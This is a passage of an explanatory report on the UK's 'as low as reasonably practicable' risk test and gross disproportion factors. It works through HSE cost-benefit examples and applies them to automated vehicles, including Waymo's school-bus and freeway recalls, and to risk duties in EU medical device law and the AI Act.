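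The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce asked the government itself to define tolerable risk for nuclear power. It also wanted regulators to treat any broadly acceptable nuclear risk as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. This would largely end the search for further reductions once a risk was low enough.

The Taskforce's most far-reaching proposal was to replace gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality throughout the 1974 Act, and to update the 2001 document to match. It argued that judges had been inconsistent, because some had required a gross disproportion between cost and risk while others had spoken only of disproportion. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about noise in knitting factories, Lord Mance described gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding.

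The UK government replied in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*. Ministers told Parliament that an independent panel would review how the nuclear industry interprets the tolerability framework. According to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the panel was due to report by June, and the government also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. This suggests that ministers may keep the phrase and clarify it, whereas the Taskforce wanted to abolish it.

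By the end of September 2026, the official clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). ONR had meanwhile published a policy emphasising that good practice is a tool for regulators and that the law does not prescribe it. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess nuclear safety, and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026).

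## How the gross disproportion test is calculated

The gross disproportion test compares two sums of money. A company may leave out a safety measure only if:

**cost of the measure > disproportion factor × value of the harm it prevents**

With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. British regulators have mostly worked with factors between about 2 and 10.

To value the harm that a measure prevents, an analyst multiplies four numbers:

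**fall in yearly probability × people harmed × value per person × years of operation**

The first figure is the yearly chance of the accident without the measure, minus the chance with it. The second is the number of people the accident would kill or injure. Analysts work out deaths, serious injuries and slight injuries separately and add the results. The last is the number of years the measure will keep reducing the risk.

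For deaths, the value per person is the "value of a prevented fatality", which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of new road schemes. The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life and the rest is for financial costs such as lost production.

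### An explosion at a chemical plant

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's checklist for these analyses, includes HSE's worked example. UKOPA is the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators. In the example, a chemical plant will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

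| Harm from one explosion | People | Value per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £25,000,000 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £5,600,000 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £2,200,000 |
| All harm | | | £32,800,000 |

A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing £32.8 million is an expected loss of £328 a year. Over 25 years that comes to £8,200, which is the whole benefit of making the explosion impossible. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. It has to justify using a lower factor.

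The limit for preventing 20 deaths is only £82,000 because the plant has just a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding during its lifetime. The limit therefore depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can check by observation. If an explosion is ten times more likely than the analysts think, the limit rises to £820,000. HSE has told its inspectors that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

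In its short guide for staff, HSE calls it obviously disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, and obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The first judgement is safe enough, but the second depends on how likely the explosion is. Suppose it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year over 25 years. Preventing it is then worth about £47,000, using the checklist's values and counting only deaths. Even if the company had to spend up to ten times that, its limit would be £470,000, and it could refuse to spend the £1 million.

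The explosion example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the later they occur. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but safety benefits at only 1.5%, on the grounds that people value safety more as they grow richer. A £1 cost in 25 years' time counts as 42p today, and a £1 safety benefit as 69p. Discounting at 1.5% reduces the benefit in the example from £8,200 to about £6,800, whereas 3.5% would reduce it to about £5,400.

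### Pricing the fix for the driving system

In the driving example, an automated system causes 60 serious injuries and a fix would reduce them to 50. At the checklist's value of £140,000 per serious injury, preventing ten is worth £1.4 million. The company must make the fix if it costs up to £1.4 million under a factor of 1, £4.2 million under a factor of 3, or £14 million under a factor of 10.

| Price of the fix | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
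|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500,000 | 0.4 | Required | Required | Required |
| £3 million | 2.1 | Not required | Required | Required |
| £10 million | 7.1 | Not required | Not required | Required |
| £5 billion | 3,571 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The factor affects whether a fix is required only when the fix costs between £1.4 million and £14 million. A software correction that costs less than £1.4 million is required even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

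The value of an injury matters as much as the factor. The £140,000 is a 2003 figure, and today's equivalent would be higher. HSE's current list has no category for serious injuries. The nearest is an injury that causes a week or more off work, which HSE values at £45,600 on average, presumably because many such injuries are fairly mild. At that value the ten injuries total £456,000, so a company using a factor of 1 could refuse even the £500,000 fix. HSE advises analysts to check that its categories suit the injuries they are studying, and its categories probably don't suit these ten.

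The factor also depends on the system's own level of risk, because HSE expects a higher factor where people face a higher risk. If such systems did all of America's driving, and deaths fell in the same proportion as injuries, the average person would have about a 1 in 14,500 chance of dying on the road each year. That is close to HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, which suggests a factor nearer 10 than 2.

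### Where the factors come from

The usual disproportion factors date from the Sizewell B inquiry, where HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE describes these as a starting point for its nuclear inspectors and says its inspectors of other hazardous installations use similar rules of thumb.

HSE has not been consistent about what the factor of 10 means. In the draft checklist, it is roughly the most a company should expect. In HSE's guidance on hazardous installations, since withdrawn, it was the minimum at the boundary of unacceptable risk. Near the bottom of the tolerable region, the minimum was 1 or possibly 2, and inspectors used professional judgement in between. In another withdrawn guide, for major chemical sites, HSE wrote only that an upper value of 10 "has been suggested" and that the way the factor should rise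 with risk "is still unclear".

Some industries have settled on a number anyway. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10 to pipeline companies that have not already chosen their own. Ireland's energy regulator requires a factor of at least 2 and asks for a robust justification for anything below 10.

UKOPA illustrates the method with invented figures for two stretches of gas pipeline. It divides the yearly cost of each measure by the number of casualties the measure is expected to prevent each year, rather than starting with a total benefit. It then compares this cost per casualty prevented with £2.5 million, the value it places on preventing a fatality.

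| Measure | Cost per year | Cost per casualty prevented | Cost ÷ £2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete slabs over the pipe, suburb | £3,125 | £8.6 million | 3.4 |
| Twice-weekly patrols, suburb | £2,700 | £10.2 million | 4.1 |
| Concrete slabs over the pipe, countryside | £9,375 | £25.4 million | 10.1 |
| Thicker pipe, countryside | £25,000 | £62.3 million | 24.9 |

The operator could refuse all four measures with a factor of 3, but with UKOPA's factor of 10 it could not refuse either suburban measure as too expensive. UKOPA treats the rural slabs as borderline and the thicker rural pipe as grossly disproportionate.

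Even the thicker pipe may not be clearly unreasonable, because it exceeds UKOPA's limit by a factor of only 2.5. According to HSE's draft checklist, some inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless a company has used the most cautious value, exceeding the limit by less than that factor is not compelling evidence that a measure is unreasonable. HSE therefore expects companies to repeat the calculation with different assumptions, especially when they want to use it to reject a measure.

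HSE gives two reasons for not defining "gross". The courts have never given authoritative guidance on what counts as gross, and HSE thinks inspectors must judge each case separately. A fixed factor would also make the test look more precise than it is, since doubling an uncertain probability has the same effect as doubling the factor. But without a definition, a company can't be sure in advance how much an inspector or a court will expect it to spend.

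The UK government promised to consult on a legal definition for nuclear power by summer 2026 and intended to finalise any changes by the end of that year. Its summary of the case law states the test backwards, as whether the *benefit* of a measure is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

### Which costs count

A company may count the cost of buying, installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training people to use it. It may count only its own costs, and only for a version that works, without what the draft checklist calls "gold plating or deluxe measures". HSE does not require it to count the damage an accident would do to its reputation or share price.

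Some measures also save the company money. If the driving fix prevents crashes, it also reduces repair bills. HSE subtracts these savings from the cost instead of adding them to the safety benefit. This makes a large difference because the factor multiplies only the benefit. With a factor of 10, a £1 million saving in repairs lowers the net cost by £1 million, but counting it as a safety benefit would raise the spending limit by £10 million.

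A company can count the time a measure takes as part of its cost. This includes the wages of staff who work on the measure and the business lost if the company has to shut down solely to install it. But HSE distinguishes lost production from postponed production. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform can still be sold afterwards, so the company can count the interest it loses by selling later and any extra operating costs, but not the price of the oil.

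This distinction could decide whether a robotaxi company has to install a fix. Suppose a fix to the driving system costs £500,000 and would take the fleet off the road for a month, losing £6 million in profit. The total of £6.5 million is 4.6 times the £1.4 million benefit, so the company could refuse under a factor of 3. But if the cars wear out with mileage rather than age, they would earn the missing month's profit at the end of their lives, perhaps five years later. At a discount rate of 3.5%, that delay costs about £950,000, which brings the total to £1.45 million, and the company would have to install the fix.

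When lost production is a major reason for refusing a measure, HSE also expects the company to show that it could not do the work during planned downtime. A robotaxi company that can update its cars overnight while they charge would have almost no lost business to count.

Under the draft checklist, companies cannot use a calculation to justify an intolerable risk or "what is evidently poor engineering". Britain's rail regulator applies the same legal duty, and ORR (2016) is its separate guide for staff on what railway companies may include in the calculation.

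### When a safety measure moves risk to other people

If a measure makes some people safer and others less safe, HSE subtracts the added harm from the benefit. Its example is a factory that replaces a large storage tank with drums. The neighbours are safer because the factory stores less of the dangerous substance, but the workers who change the drums face more risk.

Harm from delay could enter the calculation in the same way. In the earlier example of a delayed launch, human drivers cause about three extra injuries if the fix takes a month and 120 if it takes three years. Suppose the fix then prevents ten injuries a year for five years. A one-month delay reduces the benefit from 50 injuries prevented to about 47. A three-year delay makes the benefit negative, so no disproportion factor could make the delay compulsory.

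Injuries caused by the delay are subtracted from the benefit instead of being added to the cost, so the factor multiplies them too. An injury that the delay causes therefore counts as much as one that the fix prevents.

But much of this harm may fall outside the calculation, because HSE counts the added risk "only to the extent over which the duty holder exercises control". The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance for the nuclear industry, likewise limits ALARP assessments to the risk and sacrifice associated with the dutyholder's own business.

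A taxi firm replacing its own drivers controls how they work, so it could presumably count the injuries they would cause during a delay. A start-up that has never employed a driver does not control the people who would drive in place of its cars, so it would probably have to leave those injuries out. The two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same fix on the same streets, which is hard to defend if the purpose is to prevent injuries.

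Under the *Ways of Working* guidance, ONR can consider some wider factors in its overall decision, even though they are irrelevant to whether the company has complied. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants the government to go further. It estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and objects that regulators cannot consider this in individual decisions. A developer of automated cars could similarly object if regulators could not consider the road deaths its cars might prevent.

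### Is the factor justified?

Economists object that a factor above 1 directs money to measures that save fewer lives for the same spending. If a prevented fatality is worth £2.5 million, a company subject to a factor of 10 may have to spend £25 million to prevent one death. The same money would prevent ten deaths if it were spent on measures that cost £2.5 million per death prevented. *Managing risks to the public*, the UK government's guidance on appraising such decisions, recommends using evidence-based values more consistently. According to the guidance, this should increase safety spending in some areas and curb it where the benefits do not justify the costs.

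This argument is strong for a public body with a fixed safety budget but weaker for a private company. A robotaxi operator that saves £25 million by skipping a fix is more likely to pass the money to shareholders, or to passengers through lower fares, than to give it to a hospital. Passengers might reasonably accept a little more risk for a cheaper ride, but pedestrians bear the extra risk without benefiting from the lower fare. That is a good reason to require the company to do more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify.

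The Sizewell factors fit this reasoning only partly. HSE proposed a higher factor for the public than for workers only where the public faced a high risk. Expensive safety measures can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. If a measure raises fares enough that passengers go back to driving themselves, some of them will die in crashes that are not included in the calculation.

Another argument for the factor is that risk estimates are uncertain. Suppose the chemical plant's true chance of exploding is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than the estimate of 1 in 100,000. The average of these two possibilities is about 1 in 20,000, five times the original estimate, so the benefit of preventing the explosion rises from £8,200 to about £41,000. An analyst who used only the central estimate would need a factor of about 5 to get the right answer even under ordinary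 cost-benefit analysis.

An economist could reply that the analyst should account for uncertainty in the probability estimate and leave the factor at 1. HSE already asks companies for cautious estimates, so adding a high factor may count the same uncertainty twice. Uncertainty is also a weaker reason for a high factor where there are good data. A company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles can estimate ordinary injuries fairly accurately, though it may still know very little about a rare software fault that affects the whole fleet at once.

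Defenders of the factor also cite aversion to disasters, the view that 100 deaths in one explosion are worse than 100 separate deaths. HSE gives extra weight to hazards such as a major explosion in a built-up area. But HSE acknowledges in its guide for chemical sites that researchers have questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and it came to prefer a measure based on the expected number of deaths. On that measure, one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one each. HSE still expected the factor to rise with the level of risk, so aversion to disasters cannot be the only reason for it.

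There is little direct evidence of what the factor costs in practice. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* suggests that the nuclear regulator learn more about the costs of its decisions and refine its guidance on gross disproportion. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted to drop the word "gross", but campaign groups complained in *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025) that its interim report presented "no evidence at all" for its views.

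The Taskforce's final report does give examples, but they do not clearly support the change. It describes the alternatives that inspectors proposed for the Japanese-designed reactor as "grossly disproportionate". If they were, the existing test already allowed the company to refuse them. The replacement might not be any easier to apply. Under the wording quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, what is proportionate would be decided after "a multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk", so companies and inspectors would argue about the number much as they do now.

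## The case for requiring every reasonable reduction

Suppose an automated car injures a cyclist because of a fault that its maker knew about and could have corrected cheaply. The maker replies that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The cyclist wants to know why the maker left the fault in, and this comparison does not explain that, though it would be a good reply if she objected to having automated cars on the road at all. The maker could have corrected the fault and still put the cars on the road, sparing the same people from bad human drivers.

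The cyclist is not asking for her injury to count more than other people's. When the only way to protect one person is to endanger several others, the total harm matters a great deal. But correcting this fault would have endangered nobody and cost only money. Her complaint is weaker the more the correction would have cost, so it supports a duty to make reasonable reductions in risk, but not every possible one.

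Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, point out that courts already hold human drivers responsible for careless driving, however good their record. Someone with a perfect record over 40 years is still to blame if he runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. A person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Unlike a single driver, a company with thousands of cars is almost certain to hurt somebody eventually, however careful it is. It is fair to ask whether the company took the precautions available to it, but not to condemn it for every crash.

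A fixed baseline also puts the least pressure to improve on the safest companies. According to figures Axios reported, Waymo's injury crash rate is 81% below the human rate, so it could rise fivefold and still be lower than the human rate.

Courts can imprison a drunk driver who kills someone, but an automated car has no driver to punish. The Law Commissions argue that if the regulator suspends the cars only when their overall record falls below a low standard, crashes like those of drunk drivers become "an acceptable part of the enterprise". They want the regulator to be able to fine the company for breaking a road rule, or order improvements, even while the overall record is good enough, though they do not conclude that it should withdraw the cars after every such crash. Their scheme therefore compares the cars with human drivers and also imposes something close to a duty to correct faults.

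### Who bears the remaining risk

Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries in London in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars. Suppose automated cars protected everyone inside them perfectly but raised casualties among the other three groups by 15%. The total would fall from 3,722 to about 3,619. The cars would meet a better-than-human standard even though they made the streets more dangerous for anyone walking or cycling.

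Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a more extreme hypothetical example, in which robotaxis never kill their affluent passengers but triple pedestrian deaths on American roads. Total deaths would fall from about 40,000 a year to about 22,600.

ALARP alone would not rule out tripling the risk to pedestrians. With 22,600 deaths among about 333 million people, the average American would have a 1 in 15,000 chance of dying this way each year, which is within HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. The company would have to make every reasonable correction, but if none remained, the higher risk would continue. Preventing this requires a separate rule. The Law Commissions expect the British safety standard to protect existing groups of road users from greater risks than they face now.

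A rule against shifting risk onto people who get nothing in return can lead to more deaths overall. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting that vehicle to avoid endangering the pedestrians would mean 900 more deaths overall. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to reject it, but it is hard to defend leaving a fault in place when it is cheap to fix. The argument from avoidable harm is therefore stronger than the argument from risk transfer, though the two often apply to the same fault.

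The total can also conceal harm that the driving software itself causes, which Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy". For example, a manufacturer might fit a car with automatic emergency braking and then add software that drives it. If the brakes prevent more crashes than the software causes, the car can be safer than the average human-driven car, which is older and often lacks such brakes. But the same car would be safer still with the software switched off. There is some real-world evidence of such harm. Goodall estimated in 2023 that early users of one feature, which a human driver had to supervise, crashed 11% more often with it on than off. The better-than-human standard allows the manufacturer to ignore that difference. Under ALARP, it would have to explain why it did not improve or withdraw the software.

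### Koopman and Widen's six criteria

Koopman and Widen conclude that an acceptably safe automated vehicle has to meet six criteria at once:

- It causes no more harm overall than human drivers do in comparable vehicles and conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, such as pedestrians, children or road workers.
- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a human, and it drives defensively around other people's mistakes.
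- Its maker follows the industry's own safety standards, which American law does not require.
- Its maker has reduced the risk from each of the vehicle's behaviours as far as is reasonable.
- Its maker deals with ethical concerns, such as openness about crashes and fair treatment of test drivers, who can end up taking the blame for a badly run programme.

The fifth criterion is the closest to ALARP. American regulators look for an "absence of unreasonable risk", which Koopman and Widen think is more like ALARP than it seems. In both Britain and the United States, officials mostly ask whether the company should have reduced a particular risk further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm.

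The human baseline is still first on Koopman and Widen's list of criteria. They object only to treating it as sufficient, for a practical reason as well as a moral one. American roads see about one death for every 74 million miles driven, so until a company's cars have driven far enough for a fair comparison, a regulator can check little besides the other criteria. Every car in a fleet also runs the same software, so one bad update could cause a cluster of crashes that the fleet's earlier driving gave no reason to expect.

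In his later essay, Koopman treats each criterion as a minimum, so good performance on one cannot make up for failure on another. Once a vehicle meets them all, he sees "no reason to insist that perfect be the enemy of the good". This gives companies a definite point at which they have done enough, which ALARP does not. His approach is also more rigid than ALARP, since a car that halved road deaths but appreciably raised the risk to motorcyclists would fail. Koopman accepts that meeting every criterion may save fewer lives at first, but expects the total to improve later.

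### Would a human have avoided the crash?

Koopman also predicts that statistics will matter little to the public. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that after each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and will give the company almost no credit for the crashes its cars prevented.

Koopman's main example is an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involving Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped. The robotaxi then started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Koopman lists five things that the car or the company's staff did badly, such as speeding up towards her while she was in the crosswalk and failing to call the emergency services. He expects people to find the dragging hardest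 to forgive, because any reasonable driver would have remembered that somebody was under the car.

This is plausible as a forecast, but public anger is a poor guide to whether a company did wrong. Koopman admits that hindsight will affect people's judgements and that most drivers think they are better than average. He also accepts that the public may become more forgiving if robotaxis turn out to be ten or a hundred times safer.

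Comparing each crash with what a human would have done can also set too low a standard. Cruise's car could have stopped before hitting the pedestrian, but only by reacting faster than an alert person could, so a human driver would have had an excuse. If the computer could have reacted fast enough, ALARP would require the company to explain why the computer didn't.

### Waymo and the school buses

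The fault behind the dispute in Austin, much like the one that injured the imaginary cyclist, was specific and known to the company. On 17 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. In its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

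Waymo had installed a correction on every affected car by 17 November, a month after the investigation opened. When it filed the recall on 10 December, it believed it had already fixed the fault. The filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A regulator that counted only injuries would therefore have given this fault no weight until a car hit a child.

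Incidents continued after the correction. The school district reported another on 1 December, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two more, from 12 and 14 January 2026. By then the district had documented 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. If the fault ended then, the repair came about five months after the federal investigation began.

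Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency's new query is not a finding against the company. Most of the incidents the agency counted came after the update, but that does not prove the update was useless. The cars may have met far more school buses in the months after it than in the weeks before, and the agency has not published the total.

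When Waymo announced the recall, it cited its overall safety record but did not offer that record as a reason to leave the fault alone. *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses* quotes the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that Waymo's cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" and that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

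The comparison with humans mattered more in the argument about what to do in the meantime. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times, as the district wanted. Waymo kept driving at those times, citing a comparison of its updated cars with human drivers. A company with a duty to make every reasonable reduction in risk would also have had to consider temporary precautions until it had good evidence that the update worked. It might have kept its cars off streets where buses were stopping, which would have disrupted service much less than a pause of eight hours a day. The case for such a precaution grew stronger after 1 December, when another car made the mistake that the update was supposed to prevent.

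### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In the second case, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because their software could let them drive into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that there had been more than a dozen incidents, and that Waymo updated the software and stopped using freeways for a time.

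The problem recurred after the cars returned to the freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After that, it reports, California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country and said that nobody was hurt.

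On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that one recall concerned 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final fix. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. That sounds like the school-bus fault, in which the cars also set off too soon, though the causes may differ.

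Waymo had therefore known about the danger for at least five months and still could not fully correct it. The company can't reasonably be blamed for failing to install software that did not exist, but it could keep its cars off freeways at any time, and did so twice. Under ALARP, the main question would be whether Waymo had enough evidence in the summer to end the first pause.

Besides losing fares, a pause in freeway service could put passengers at greater risk by moving their rides to city streets. The Law Commissions note that motorways are safer per mile than other roads. Waymo would have to weigh that risk against the danger to road workers, who have no say in the decision and may have little protection from a car that enters a closed lane.

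The Fortune report also covered Waymo's finding that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California could restrict the cars without disputing this finding. It barred them from the roads where the fault was dangerous but let them keep running on city streets, so the public kept much of the benefit. A regulator that could act only on the cars' overall safety record would have had no reason to intervene.

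### Is "reasonably practicable" too vague?

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked how automated vehicles could be made "as safe as reasonably practicable", and 78 people and organisations replied. Most wrote about testing, monitoring and safety cases, according to the analysis of responses in *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022). A University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, for instance, wanted manufacturers to justify their treatment of each risk in the safety case.

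A few objected to the test itself. The law firm Burges Salmon said the phrase "carries too much interpretational 'baggage'" from old mining legislation, and that using it without a statutory definition would cause significant safety and efficiency problems. BLM Law, another firm, said the phrase "lacks any measurable or practicable meaning" and could produce an inconsistent standard.

Parliament could meet the first objection by writing a definition for vehicles. The second is harder to answer, because the disputes over nuclear reactors show that inspectors and companies can argue for years about what is reasonable. But comparisons with human drivers are hard to measure too. Oxbotica, a developer of driving software, told the Law Commissions that none of the three human standards they suggested could be measured accurately. By contrast, deciding that a car should wait for a school bus doesn't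 require data from a hundred million miles of driving. The duty is clearest when a company knows about a fault and can correct it cheaply, and it becomes vaguer as the fix gets more expensive and its benefit less certain.

The responses also show a limit that the critics did not mention. Sometimes someone other than the developer would have to take the cheapest precaution. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for insurers, warned that contractors often cover old motorway lane markings with tar, and that the black lines this leaves could confuse a car's sensors. Removing the lines properly might cost less than teaching every car to ignore them, but a duty on the developer does not oblige a road authority to remove them.

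### Would the duty favour slow developers?

What is practicable depends on what a company can do. Pinsent Masons, also a law firm, said the standard would be "incredibly dependent on emergent technology". A company with weak engineers might truthfully say that a correction would take three years, while a rival with better engineers would have to make it in a month. A company that never looked for faults might claim that it had none to correct.

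Good practice partly solves the first problem. Once one developer has corrected a fault, the regulator can evaluate the correction and expect others to match it. The leading company is still at a disadvantage because it pays to work out the correction, though it also gets safer cars before its rivals do. The better-than-human bar also helps, because it keeps a slow developer's cars off the road while they are more dangerous than human drivers, whatever the reason for the delay.

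Not knowing about a hazard is a weaker excuse, because the British duty covers foreseeable hazards and puts the burden of proof on the company. A robotaxi operator can also search its own recordings. NHTSA concluded from one reported incident and a weekly mileage figure that there had probably been other incidents, and Waymo could have done so at least as easily.

### Does product liability already do the work?

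If a defective car injures someone, the victim can sue the manufacturer. Germany's ethics commission wanted product liability to govern harm from automated driving. A company that expects to pay for its defects has a reason to fix them, even if no further duty requires it to.

Koopman and Widen think victims should have this option but that it is poorly suited to ordinary crashes. They want courts to hold a computer driver to the same standard as a human driver, and to make the manufacturer liable when it falls short, because this would be cheaper and quicker. A victim could then win by showing that the car ran a red light, without needing experts to find the flaw in its software.

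Either kind of lawsuit normally requires that someone has suffered harm. The parents of a child who got safely across the road in front of a Waymo car would have little to sue for. American recall law partly fills this gap, since NHTSA can act on a dangerous behaviour before it injures anyone. The test for unreasonable risk also takes account of alternative designs and whether eliminating the risk is feasible. But Koopman and Widen observe that recalls usually follow many complaints, and sometimes several injuries. In Britain, prosecutors can bring a case under the 1974 Act over the risk alone.

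Liability also gives companies a weaker incentive than ALARP does. A company that thinks only about lawsuits will fix a fault if the fix costs less than the compensation and legal fees it expects to avoid. At best, this resembles ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a disproportion factor of 1. The incentive is weaker still when victims cannot afford to sue or never learn that the company knew about the fault.

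## Two other answers: reduce risk as far as possible, or apply both tests

ALARP allows a company to leave a known danger in place if removing it would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. European medical device law has at times not accepted that justification. Other rules set a numerical limit on risk, or require a system to outperform humans and then keep improving.

### "As far as possible" in medical device law

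Makers of medical devices in Europe have to reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP). For years they could treat this as much the same as ALARP. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, they could weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, while strongly favouring safety. They normally scored each risk by its probability and severity, and did nothing more about risks with low scores.

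The European Commission objected in 2010. According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, by Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, the 2012 European edition of the standard then required makers to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

The organisations that certify devices reported that the change had created uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". One piece of industry advice was that makers should put any analysis of a risk's economic impact in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino interpret this as advice to conceal the analysis. It could also have been ordinary record-keeping, but either way the certifiers would not have seen how cost affected the decision.

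The EU's 2017 medical device regulation defines the duty more narrowly. Makers must reduce risks as far as they can "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, a surgeon's electrical cutting tool would be less dangerous at very low power but would no longer work, so its maker need not turn the power down that far. This definition takes account of harm to patients but does not mention money. ISO's later guidance gives money a limited role, because a precaution could make a device so expensive that patients cannot get it.

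### From the Commission's draft to the final AI Act

In 2021 the Commission proposed the same duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. It copied the words "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out the definition. Read literally, the draft required every possible reduction in risk, even one that was very expensive or made the system less useful.

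Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both proposed changes. The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, includes elements of both proposals.

| | Commission's draft | Parliament's amendments | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How far to reduce risk by design** | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
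| **Test for the remaining risk** | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| **Which risks to look for** | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| **Weighing precautions against the system's benefits** | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |

The Council also limited Article 9 to risks that a developer can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The final Act therefore uses reasonableness to determine which risks a developer must address, but does not explicitly use it to determine how far the developer must reduce them.

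Lawyers can read Article 9's requirement to reduce risk as far as "technically feasible" in at least three ways. Suppose a hospital's AI system needs a fix that costs €10 million and would prevent injuries worth €1.4 million. Read literally, Article 9 requires the developer to make the fix, and would do so even if it cost €5 billion. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads Article 9 as an ALARP duty, which ends when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The cost here is about seven times the benefit, so the developer would have to make the fix if the limit were 10 times the benefit, but not if it were 3 times. On a third reading, the Act requires only ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because Article 9 calls for an "appropriate balance" and the Act is also meant to support innovation, so the developer could refuse to make the fix.

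Article 9 does not contain the words "grossly disproportionate", so Teichmann's reading depends on the Act's general emphasis on proportionality. But the literal reading does not easily explain why lawmakers added so many references to what is reasonable and appropriate.

Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon. The duty was going to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, it will now apply from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish their technical standards. Regulators will presume that a developer who follows the published standards complies with the Act.

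### Is the strict wording unworkable?
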